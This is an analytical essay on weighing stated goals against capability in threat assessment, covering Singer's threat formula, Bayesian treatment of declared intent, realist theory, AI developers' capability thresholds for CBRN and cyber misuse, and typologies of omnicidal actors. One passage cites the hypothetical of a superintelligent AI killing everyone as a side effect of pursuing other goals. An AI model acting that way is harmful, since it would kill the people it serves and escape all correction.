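# Stated Goals and Catastrophic Intent in AI Threat Assessment

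## Intent, capability and what a stated goal can tell an analyst

Threat assessment is the work of judging who might do serious harm, how likely they are to try, and how much damage they could do. Governments assess hostile states and terrorist groups, and police forces assess people who make threats. AI companies now do something similar when they judge, before releasing a model, whether it could help somebody build a weapon. Stated goals are awkward evidence for all of them, because some people who intend great harm say so in advance and some say nothing, while far more people say terrible things and never act on them. People who study war have long disagreed about how much weight to give what an actor says it wants, compared with what it is able to do. AI makes the question more pressing because a capable model may give people who want to do harm the skill they previously lacked.

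Catastrophic intent means intent to kill on a very large scale, up to all of humanity. An omnicidal actor is one who wants everyone dead. Much of the writing on the subject concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### Motive, stated goal, intent and capability

In everyday speech, people don't usually distinguish between motive, stated goal, intent and capability. A motive is the reason an actor wants an outcome, such as revenge, religious duty or the wish to end suffering. A stated goal is what the actor says it wants to bring about, in public or in private. Intent is a settled aim to act, which goes beyond wishing for the outcome or believing it would be good. Capability is the skill, people, money, materials and time the actor has to carry out the act.

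The Islamic State offers an example of each. Its members' motive was religious duty as they understood it, and its stated goal was a caliphate, a single state ruling over all Muslims. Its actions showed its intent to use chemical weapons. According to an analysis from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, the group recruited a specialist team and carried out at least 76 chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and 2017. Its capability was modest. Few members had advanced technical training, so the group mostly used low-grade mustard agent, never mastered nerve agents such as sarin, and caused relatively few casualties. An analyst could have learned little about the mustard agent from the stated goal, because a group can pursue a caliphate with rifles and truck bombs. An analyst could also infer little from the low casualty count about how many people the group was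 willing to kill.

Official definitions are looser than this. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS 2010) defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". Under that wording, a person who daydreams about the end of humanity has intent. The lexicon's annotation is tighter and ties an adversary's intent to a particular type of attack or target.

Scholars of international relations make yet another set of distinctions. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), uses "political intentions" to mean a state's foreign policy plans, which she distinguishes from the motives behind them. She classifies states as expansionist, status quo or, in between, opportunistic. An opportunistic state would like more power and may have contingent plans for taking it, but holds back while the likely losses look high.

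The opportunistic category applies fairly well to individuals, and it matters a good deal for AI. Someone who would like to see a massacre but thinks it is impossible has no settled aim to act. That person may form one if a massacre starts to look feasible. Capability can therefore affect intent, which complicates any method that estimates the two separately and then combines them.

### Threat as a product

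Defence analysts have a standard way of combining them. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer, an American political scientist. Singer's formula was:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula uses the words "perception" and "estimated" because it describes how dangerous an actor looks to an observer, who may be wrong about both factors.

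Multiplying the two factors matters because adding them would make a large arsenal count as a threat whoever owned it. With multiplication, there is no threat if either intent or capability is zero. This fits the way governments behave. Washington, for example, does not worry about British nuclear weapons. A government can therefore reduce a threat by lowering either factor. Singer wanted to lower capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat went away because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. But a scoring exercise in 2025, described below, put Russia's will to harm the United States at 7.7 out of 10. Intent had gone and come back within a working lifetime, while Russia kept a vast nuclear arsenal throughout. This is one reason many planners dislike relying on intent.

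The formula is most relevant to AI when capability is close to zero. Suppose an analyst scores both factors from 0 to 10 and gives an angry loner a 9 for will and 0.5 for capability. The product is 4.5, and one extra point of capability triples it to 13.5. For somebody whose will is 1, the same extra point raises the product only from 0.5 to 1.5. Each added point of capability raises the product by the actor's will score. By this arithmetic, a technology that spreads skill evenly through a population would raise the threat most among people with a strong wish to do harm. "Uplift" is AI developers' term for the improvement a model gives a user over the other resources the user already has. Capabilities near zero are the hardest to estimate, and an analyst who cannot tell a capability of 0.1 from one of 0.3 can be off by a factor of three in the result.

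Multiplying is justified when the numbers are probabilities. DHS splits the likelihood of a successful attack into the likelihood that somebody attempts it and the likelihood that the attempt, if made, succeeds. If the chance of an attempt is 1% and one attempt in ten works, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1%. Scores out of ten are not probabilities, so a 7 for will does not mean a 70% chance of anything. DHS calls methods that use such scores semi-quantitative, and cautions that their numbers mean nothing outside the method that produced them.

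### Scoring will and capability

*An Era of Hybrid Collusion* (Miller, Sheagley et al., 2026) applies the rule to sixteen armed and criminal groups and four states, rating their will and capability to attack the US homeland. Graduate students at Pennsylvania State University wrote it from open sources at the US Army's request, but it is not an official Army product. Analysts scored each actor from 0 to 10 on will and on capability, averaged their scores for each, and multiplied the two averages.

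The will score draws on ideology, grievances and publicly expressed hostility. To score a 10, a group must have harm to the United States as a "core, stated goal" and must also have demonstrated its commitment, for instance by regularly plotting attacks. A group scores a 5 if its grievances are mostly local but it could turn on Americans if provoked.

| Actor | Will | Capability | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
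| China | 8.0 | 10.0 | 80.0 |
| Russia | 7.7 | 10.0 | 77.0 |
| Iran | 7.3 | 7.7 | 56.2 |
| Al-Shabaab (Somalia, allied to al-Qaeda) | 7.3 | 6.7 | 48.9 |
| Islamic State, Sahel Province | 5.3 | 5.0 | 26.5 |

Iran and al-Shabaab have the same will score, so capability alone separates them. That is the method working as its designers meant it to.

The will score for China is harder to defend. According to the profile itself, China "has not shown the intent to attack the U.S. homeland", which is what the will score is supposed to measure. On the students' scale, an 8 describes an actor that would readily attack American people or property given a viable chance. The profile instead documents an ambition to displace the United States as the leading power. That goal may be worrying, but the students scored it as an intent to attack. A 4 for will, which describes actors who would strike only in very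 specific situations, would have given China a total of 40, below al-Shabaab.

Drug cartels present the opposite problem. By the students' account, they do more aggregate damage to the United States than any of the other groups, yet they rank low because they see the country as a market and feel no ideological hostility towards it. A score based on hostility will miss harm done for money. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and the risk that a single number hides thresholds. They add that a sudden influx of funding, weapons, technology or personnel can rapidly change what an actor is able to do, which describes the AI problem rather well, although the passage is not about AI.

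Two honest observers of the same adversary can also fill in Singer's formula quite differently. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the United States judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders tended to trust vivid information, such as their own impressions from meeting the other side, while intelligence organisations relied on what they knew best, the adversary's military inventory.

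### States, armed groups and individuals

*Appendix E Glossary* reproduces the department's definition of an adversary, which covers individuals, groups, organizations and governments. For AI, it is enough to consider states, armed groups and individuals, because the balance between will and capability differs so much among them.

States are few and have the most capability. In the Penn State exercise, the four states averaged 9.18 for capability, against 6.0 for the other groups. States also have territory and populations to lose, so other states can deter them. Armed groups with an ideology often score higher on will than states do and are harder to deter, but a lack of expertise has usually held them back. Individuals are hard to assess because there are billions of them and an analyst knows nothing about the intentions of most, though nearly all have no wish to kill anyone and no means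 of doing it on a large scale.

A threat model is a written account of who might misuse a system, for what purpose and by what route. The people in it who are trying to cause harm are called threat actors. An AI company has to write its threat model before release, so it must choose assumptions about those actors without a record of AI-assisted catastrophes to draw on. These assumptions affect how the company should interpret a safety test. An AI model that gives no help to a state weapons laboratory might help a lone student a great deal, and a funded group with one trained biologist to a lesser extent. Testing can measure how much the model helps each of them, but not how many such students or groups exist or how hard they would try.

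AI may also change the evidence that analysts use to judge intent. The European Leadership Network piece, from soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, pointed out that would-be poisoners used to depend on intermediaries and online manuals, both of which leave traces that police can find. A language model can replace both, which would increase capability and leave fewer warning signs. However, a conversation with a commercial AI service also leaves a record, which the company can screen.

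### How far a declaration should move an analyst

An analyst needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio to judge how much weight to give someone's declared wish to kill a great many people. A base rate is how common something is in a population before considering evidence about a particular case. A likelihood ratio is how many times as often a piece of evidence appears when a hypothesis is true as when it is false.

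The following numbers are illustrative, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. One person in a million will attempt a mass-casualty attack. Of those who will, 60% declare it beforehand. Of everybody else, one in 10,000 says similar things without meaning them. In a population of ten million, that gives:

| | Declares | Stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attempt an attack | 6 | 4 | 10 |
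| Will not | about 1,000 | about 9,999,000 | 9,999,990 |

The likelihood ratio of a declaration is 60% divided by 0.01%, or 6,000. Multiplying the starting odds of one in a million by 6,000 gives odds of about 0.006 to 1, a probability of roughly 0.6%. Counting from the table gives the same answer, since six of the 1,006 people who declare will attempt an attack.

A declaration is therefore very strong evidence. It raises the probability that a stranger is a real attacker some 6,000-fold, which hardly anything else an analyst could learn would do, so anyone who dismisses such statements as mere talk is ignoring valuable information. Yet more than 99% of the people who make them are harmless, about 167 for every real attacker. Whether 0.6% is high depends on the proposed response. It is easily enough to justify a conversation or a second look at a file, but far too low to justify a prison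 sentence.

Silence is much less informative. Its likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 99.99%, or about 0.4, so the probability that a person who says nothing is an attacker falls only from one in a million to one in two and a half million. Four of the ten attackers are among the ten million people who say nothing, and a system that monitors only declarations will miss them however well it works.

If 90% of attackers declared their intent instead of 60%, the probability after a declaration would rise only to 0.9%. If harmless people said such things ten times less often, it would rise to nearly 6%. The value of a declaration therefore depends heavily on how often harmless people say similar things, which is harder to measure. Studies of leakage, meaning an attacker's disclosure of intent to others before the act, start from known attackers, so they mostly help estimate the 60% figure. Estimating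 the other rate requires counting people who made such statements and did not act on them.

The base rate matters just as much. In a class of actors where one in a thousand will attempt an attack, perhaps because they have already taken up arms, the same declaration implies a probability of about 86% if the likelihood ratio stays at 6,000. The ratio would probably fall in practice, since armed groups make many threats. Further evidence can also raise the probability. If an individual who has made a declaration then does something a hundred times more common among attackers than among harmless talkers, the probability rises from 0.6% to more than a third. Such acts are often costly signals, which an actor with different aims would find too burdensome to imitate.

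### Four views

Analysts who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do with a declared goal. Some plan against capability alone, because intentions are hard to read and can change faster than arsenals. Others take declared goals seriously, because some people who announce monstrous aims mean them, and wrongly disbelieving them could do enormous harm. A third group trusts conduct over words and looks at what an actor builds, buys and gives up. A fourth tries to estimate how many people want a catastrophe at all, rather than studying a particular actor, because a technology available to everybody will be available to those people too.

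## The case for planning against capability alone

Planners who set intent aside usually begin with lead times. A government that wants new submarines or a hardened power grid has to start years before it needs them, while a neighbour's intentions can change in an afternoon, for example through a coup. If a defence takes ten years to build and hostility takes one year to develop, a planner who starts at the first signs of hostility will finish nine years late. Lying makes this worse, because an aggressor gains most from seeming peaceful when its victim most needs to know the truth. On this view, the safer course is worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most harm an actor could do as if it had already decided to do it.

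Planning against capability alone works best when the possible loss is enormous, the precaution is cheap, and no credible analyst thinks an attack is extremely unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss from an attack. It pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand. If analysts' estimates of that chance run from 1% to 30%, the precaution is worthwhile even at the lowest estimate, so they don't need to agree about the adversary's intent. But if the estimates run from one in a million to one in a hundred, the decision depends on which of them is right.

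### The realist argument

The most developed version of the view comes from realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do by power and insecurity. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, its best-known living proponent, assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that every great power has some ability to attack the others, and that none can be certain what the others intend. He also assumes that great powers want to survive and act rationally to do so. He concludes that even a state that wants only safety will try to become as powerful as it can, because its own strength is the only protection that doesn't depend on the goodwill of others.

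The argument depends largely on the premise about intentions. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, defended it at length in a 2014 article, "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", and summarised the case in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, a handful of people keep such plans to themselves, and they can lie if pressed.

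Rosato acknowledges that many experts think intentions can be inferred indirectly, but he disputes their proposals. To the suggestion that states seeking security are peaceful and states seeking dominance are not, he answers that historians with full access to the archives still disagree about which of these Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought, and that a state seeking security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. To the suggestion that states trust others that share their ideology, he answers that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. This example works only if the Kaiser's Germany counts as liberal, which many scholars would dispute. Rosato also argues that democratic leaders can usually win the public over, and that the record shows democracies to be no more peaceful than other states.

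Other experts look at behaviour, since a peaceful state could cut its arsenal, buy mainly defensive weapons or join institutions that forbid aggression. Rosato replies that great powers rarely make deep cuts because these would leave them exposed. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Institutions cannot force powerful members to obey the rules, so membership proves little. Past conduct is a guide only if the leader, the leader's goals and the circumstances all stay the same.

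Peaceful states also have reasons to mislead, since looking aggressive may deter an attacker. Rosato considers all of these difficulties small compared with the difficulty of knowing what a state will want in twenty years, under leaders who may not yet hold office.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, challenged Rosato's article in the journal that had published it. The best reply to Rosato is that planners seldom need to be confident about a rival's intentions, even though he shows that they can't be. They only need to know that one rival is much more likely to attack than another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is hostile, and it then gives five separate signs of peaceful intent, each twice as common among peaceful states as among hostile ones. Each sign is weak evidence, but together they have a likelihood ratio of 32 and lower the chance of hostility to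 about 0.8%. Rosato could fairly object that the signs aren't independent, because a government that fakes one will probably fake the others too. That would weaken the inference, but the signs would still be some evidence of peaceful intent.

Governments do distinguish between rivals. Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, disputes several famous cases of trust, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States around 1900, and finds mistrust and a struggle for advantage in each. He may be right, but Britain entered a naval race with Germany before 1914 and not with the United States. This suggests that it mistrusted Germany more, and a theory in which every great power's intentions are equally hard to read has trouble explaining that difference.

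The reply is much weaker about the distant future. An estimate of 0.8% today is a poor guide to 2046, which a navy ordering ships this year has to plan for. Growing capability may also change how a state behaves even if its goals stay the same. In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters about how to read China's aims, one of the critics argues that Beijing's operational tempo and tolerance for risk have risen with its capabilities, whatever its official statements suggest about continuity. Estimates of intent are therefore most useful for decisions that a government can revisit within a few years, while Rosato's argument is stronger for commitments that last decades.

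### Capability thresholds

AI companies have arrived at a similar position for practical reasons. Many publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for testing their strongest models and limiting severe harm from them. Most of these rules require the company to add safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. The company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. The model's ability triggers these requirements, even without evidence that a terrorist group is interested in using it.

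The companies also act before they are sure that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI brought in stricter rules for one of its newer models after testing, announcing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Anthropic switched on stricter protections against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because of how the model had performed in evaluations. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian parliament that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", which explains why companies fall back on this standard.

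That quotation comes from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. It is the most useful study of whom these policies are meant to stop. Zhang took the policies of all twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of a threat actor from the parts on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the descriptions concern skill and resources. For CBRN weapons, Amazon's actor is "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Meta includes "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors". The most specific description comes from Magic, a coding start-up, whose cyberattacker is a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe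 no actor in either domain.

Only a few words in Zhang's table describe what an attacker wants. OpenAI mentions "terrorists", G42, an Emirati company, refers to "even a determined actor", and Magic's undergraduate is "malicious". These words rule out people with no wish to do harm, but they don't distinguish an extortionist who needs a living victim to pay from someone who wants no survivors. Zhang's main complaint, though, is that terms such as "well-resourced" and "medium-skilled" have no agreed meaning, so two companies can appear to measure the same risk while imagining quite different attackers.

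Some of the policies have changed since Zhang's survey. Anthropic has revised its policy three times, and its website still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current on 2 December 2026. The May revision rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In April the policy had given "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the relevant threat actors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold now depends on whether a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The new wording is far clearer about the attackers' resources but no clearer about why they would want a pandemic. A footnote does say that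 Anthropic has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors, which presupposes some view of who those actors are.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The new document includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" among the risks of cyber offence. OpenAI takes the actors' malice as given and measures the barriers. The Google DeepMind wording in Zhang's table dates from September 2025, and Meta's from 8 April 2026.

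Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closer to treating the attacker separately, analysing each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. But its experiments compare eighteen language models on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols and finding hidden files on a server, and laboratories have no comparable test for threat sources.

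### Six attributes and an imagined researcher

To replace vague descriptions, Zhang proposes a standard profile with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Zhang drew the tiers from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybercrime. The money tiers, for instance, are based partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The table gives the lowest and highest tier of each attribute and Zhang's example of a "radicalized graduate researcher" in microbiology.

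| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Types prompts into existing products | Redefines what the field thinks possible | Second of five tiers |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Some specific expertise |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 people or more | Works alone |
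| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months |

The tiers allow 12,500 different profiles, and all six attributes are capacities. Zhang explicitly bases the scheme on the capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI. The researcher is "radicalized" in the example's name and "ideologically committed" in its description, but the profile includes neither fact. A doctoral student with no harmful intent, the same training and bench space, no money and a chapter due in the spring would have the same profile.

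Suppose the researcher does mean harm. The motive might be revenge on a supervisor who ended the researcher's career. The intended victims would then be a few people in one building, harm that spread further would defeat the purpose, and the researcher might give up if the university reopened the case. Or the researcher might believe that human life is a mistake and want everyone dead. The researcher would then want the harm to spread, no concession from the university would help, the threat of prison or death might not be a deterrent, and a small success would be a reason to try again. The police, and anyone estimating the likely number of deaths, would want to know the motive before anything else about the researcher. They couldn't learn it from the profile, because the researcher's skills, laboratory, money and time are the same in both cases.

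Zhang could reply that the profile is only meant to help developers design tests, and that the omission matters less for that purpose. The researcher in the profile already knows the biology, so Zhang recommends testing whether a model helps with planning, and using participants with real expertise instead of second-year undergraduates. That advice is sound whichever motive the researcher has, since a model that could help the avenger through a logistical problem could probably help the omnicidal version too.

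Even so, some of the capacities depend partly on motive. Zhang defines time horizon as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, and how long people persist depends on how badly they want the result. Financial tier also depends on motive, since a person with $40,000 in savings is in the second tier if willing to spend all of it on an attack and in the first if willing to spend only $500. Zhang's evidence also comes from people who had already decided to cause harm. The planning times, for example, come from 272 cases in a database of American terrorism, about a fifth of which took ten days or less to plan. Those cases show what means these people had, but not how many others had the same means and never thought of using them that way.

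### Ranking, arms races and experts

Ignoring intent amounts to giving every actor the same score for it. China and Russia would then tie for first place in the Penn State exercise described earlier, and Britain and France would rank above every armed group on the list if the students had included them. No government could allocate its budget that way. Planners who say they look only at capability but still produce a sensible list of adversaries have normally removed the friendly states before they started. Capability can also be hard to observe, as the American misjudgement of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion showed.

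According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that its models had reached the next capability threshold. If no developer can rule out dangerous ability in any strong model, developers will no longer be able to use capability thresholds to rank strong models by risk. Differences in risk will then depend largely on each model's safeguards and who is using it.

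Arms races are a more serious drawback, and Rosato himself describes how they start. Each state is unsure of the other's intentions but keenly aware of its forces, so it strengthens its own. The other side sees a growing arsenal and does the same, which can lead to crises and even war. Rosato regards this as a tragedy that the United States and China can do little to avoid, but part of the danger comes from the planning method. Two states that each want only to be left alone can end up heavily armed against each other, and planners on both sides will believe they were right to arm. Planners who try to set intent aside also tend to judge it anyway. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* examines what she calls the capabilities thesis, which holds that observers infer an adversary's intentions from its military power. An analyst who does this is estimating intent from evidence that a frightened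 state and an aggressive one would both produce.

Anthropic's policy recommends that developers secure their models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. It adds that companies inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Membership would thus count as evidence about what a capable rival will do, and Rosato denies that institutions can provide such evidence. However, the policy calls for an enforced regime, whereas Rosato's complaint about the League of Nations and the United Nations is that they could not penalise powerful members who broke the rules.

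Judging threats by capability alone also implies that the most dangerous people in the world are the few hundred specialists described in Anthropic's new threshold, many of whom presumably spend their careers trying to prevent epidemics. Developers can partly avoid this conclusion by planning against uplift instead of total capability. A leading virologist gains little from a chatbot, and Google DeepMind accordingly singles out less well-resourced actors as "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". The problem returns when a developer has to decide which requests to block, because a vaccine researcher's questions can look much like an attacker's. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, which requires judging their intent through vetting. A policy that considered capability alone would have no grounds for exempting experts, since they could do the most with an unfiltered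 model.

### A model that serves every user

Developers can answer much of this in a way that defence ministries cannot. A ministry can choose which borders to defend, but a company that releases a model to the public serves every user at once and cannot choose which of them to plan for. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one attacker in a million people, a service with ten million users has less than a one in 20,000 chance of having no attackers. The company can therefore assume that at least one user is hostile and ask what the model would let that person do, without knowing who they are or what they want.

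The reply does depend on a claim about intent, that hostile users are common enough for a large audience to contain some. If only one person in a billion were hostile, ten million users would have about a 1% chance of including one. The case for assuming a hostile user also weakens as the audience shrinks. Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that it had left its biological weapons filters off for the contractors who chat with its models to provide feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access over eleven months. If one person in a million were an attacker, a random group of that size would have about a 5% chance of including one. Good vetting would lower that chance, but many of the outside vendors who did the vetting could not have screened out even the less sophisticated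 threat actors Anthropic plans for.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also learn about its users after release. It can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues on this basis that misuse of such models is relatively low-stakes, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone manages it on a large scale. This is more reassuring about fraud and minor cyberattacks than about a pathogen, where the first misuse anyone notices might be a catastrophe. A company can also decline to release a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is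 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

None of these remedies is available once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately, strip out its safeguards and train it further, and the developer cannot see this happening or recall the copies. The developer has to make one decision that covers everyone who will ever download the file, including people who intend no harm today but may intend it in five years, and people who will combine the model with tools that do not yet exist. The argument for planning against capability alone is stronger here than in any other setting where people make it. Rosato's point about future intentions applies with more force than it does to states, because a government that misjudges a rival can at least rearm.

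Developers of open-weight models have also published the least about the threat actors they are planning against. Zhang found that major ones, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely given no public account of them. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If that is right, a closed developer that screens its users carefully gains some months in which intent can make a difference, before unscreened people can download a comparable model.

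## The case for taking declared goals seriously

A developer who considers only capability cannot distinguish a researcher who wants revenge on one supervisor from an equally skilled researcher who wants everyone dead. Before an attack, the best evidence of that difference is often what each of them has said. Analysts who take declared goals seriously want threat models to include that evidence. They claim only that a stated aim makes some attacks more likely and others less likely, and that an analyst who ignores it may prepare for the wrong ones. This doesn't require believing every threat. Stated aims matter most for actors with no track record. A government has decades of arms purchases and treaties to examine, while a new cult or an angry nineteen-year-old may have left no evidence yet except their statements.

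### Tools and the people who would use them

The philosopher Émile Torres set out much of the argument in *Agential Risks* (2016). Scholars of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe fall in the quality of human life) had written a great deal about engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons but little about who would use them. Torres thought this left out half the problem. A weapon does harm only when somebody uses it, on purpose or by mistake, so the danger depends on both the weapon and its user, a combination Torres calls an "agent-tool coupling". Agential risk is the part of the danger that comes from the agent.

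Torres asks readers to imagine two worlds. One has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are peaceable and almost never violent. The other has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Anyone who counted only the technologies would wrongly fear the peaceable world more. The example shows that agents matter, but not that outsiders can find out what agents want, because Torres tells readers which species is peaceful. Rosato could accept this and reply that real planners never get that information. The case for taking declared goals seriously therefore also requires agents' statements to reveal how they differ.

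Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, acknowledges another reason to concentrate on technology, which is that people have hardly changed in 30,000 years while their tools have changed enormously. But motives may change too. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article on AI and political violence, argues that AI is disrupting labour markets and producing conditions that have historically preceded such violence. If so, AI could increase both the number of people with a grievance and what each of them can do.

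### Who would press the button

Torres then imagines that everyone on Earth has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. A person who wanted extinction would have to be both omnicidal and suicidal, in the sense of not valuing their own survival. Most violent actors do not meet both conditions. The Irish Republican Army wanted a united Ireland, which it could not have achieved by exterminating the Irish. North Korea's leaders need people to rule, and even suicide bombers usually die to help a group or cause survive.

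Torres lists five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe: people with idiosyncratic grievances, such as school shooters; ecoterrorists; religious terrorists, especially those who think they must bring on the end of the world; rogue states; and superintelligent AI. Not all of them would want extinction. Torres worries about rogue states mainly because one might impose a permanent global tyranny, and a superintelligent AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. *Who would destroy the world?* leaves out states and adds negative utilitarians, who believe that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this principle seems to imply that we should destroy humanity, since nobody would then be left to suffer.

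Torres looked for religious groups that had wanted to kill both themselves and everyone else, and found no notable ones. But requiring that a group want to die along with everyone else is too strict a filter. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) describe RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Its members expected to survive, so they would fail this test even though their plan would have killed almost everyone else.

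### Aims and motives

Torres first grouped actors by the kind of person they are, and later by what they are trying to bring about. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) proposes four aims, which fit some of the actors in this literature as follows.

| Aim | Example | Who the actor wants to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a large part of humanity | RISE | A few chosen revolutionaries |
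| Destroying civilisation | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | People living without industry |
| Provoking global violence or an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | The group's own members |
| Causing human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group | Nobody |

Torres describes aims as "largely orthogonal" to motives, so knowing why somebody is angry does not settle what they want to happen. Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front both wanted to protect wild nature from human beings, but their aims differed. Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, wanted to overthrow "the economic and technological basis of the present society". The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity an alien species and a cancer, wanted humanity to go extinct.

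If every power grid failed for good, most people died, and the survivors went back to hunting and farming, Kaczynski would achieve his goal. The Front would not, because the survivors could have children and build new power stations. If everyone instead became sterile while the factories kept running until the last worker died, the Front would achieve its goal, but Kaczynski would lose the people he wanted to free from industry. The two aims also suggest different victims. Kaczynski sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology, such as university scientists, whereas someone who wants extinction has no reason to target scientists in particular.

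Motive matters even when two actors share an aim. An environmentalist and a negative utilitarian might both want humanity to end, but the environmentalist would want animals left unharmed, while the negative utilitarian might regard their survival as a failure, since animals suffer too. Good news about the recovery of forests might change the environmentalist's mind but would mean little to the negative utilitarian. Religious motives also vary. *Defining and Distinguishing Secular and Religious Terrorism* (Gregg, 2014) identifies three goals of religious terrorism, and bringing on the apocalypse is only one of them.

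### What a goal can tell an analyst

Knowing an actor's goal, and not only that it is hostile, can help an analyst judge whom it would attack and whom it would spare. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that RISE needed a planet its members could live on, so they would have had no use for a method that made the Earth uninhabitable. An analyst who knew the group's plan could have ruled out whole classes of attack without knowing anything about its equipment.

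Joyce and Fortna (2024), in *Extremism and Terrorism*, tested whether stated goals predict how rebels treat civilians, using data on 409 rebel groups in civil wars between 1970 and 2013. They measured how far each group's stated goals at the start of its war departed from the existing political order, so that they would not label a group extreme merely because of its actions. They then counted deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Among groups fighting to control the government, those that wanted to change the state's ideology were nearly 22% more likely to use terrorism. Groups that wanted to secede were no more likely to use it than groups that wanted only autonomy.

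Joyce and Fortna's explanation for the secessionists is that a new state needs recognition from other governments, and massacring civilians makes that harder to get. They could not test this directly, and extreme aims may have no effect in territorial wars. Still, the explanation is a reason to ask whose support an actor needs. A group that wants a seat at the United Nations has a reason for restraint that someone who wants no nations to exist lacks. The study covered only groups that had already taken up arms, which limits its scope but makes its results more impressive in one respect, because stated goals helped to distinguish among groups that were all violent.

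Goals may also indicate how many deaths an actor would accept. Piazza (2009), in *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?*, found that casualty rates vary widely among Islamist groups, and that their goals and organisation explain the variation better than their shared ideology does. Groups with local political aims behaved much like secular national-liberation movements, while those with abstract, universal aims, which belonged to al-Qaeda's network, formed a distinct type. Alaimo and Tong likewise found that groups with more abstract or universal aims kill more people per attack. Membership of a global network may bring money and training as well as grander aims, so goals may not explain the whole difference. Dawson (2024), in the evidence review *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?*, reports that researchers also disagree about how much religious belief itself contributes. Even so, a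 particular group's stated goals are more useful for planning than the label "Islamist", which is clearly too broad.

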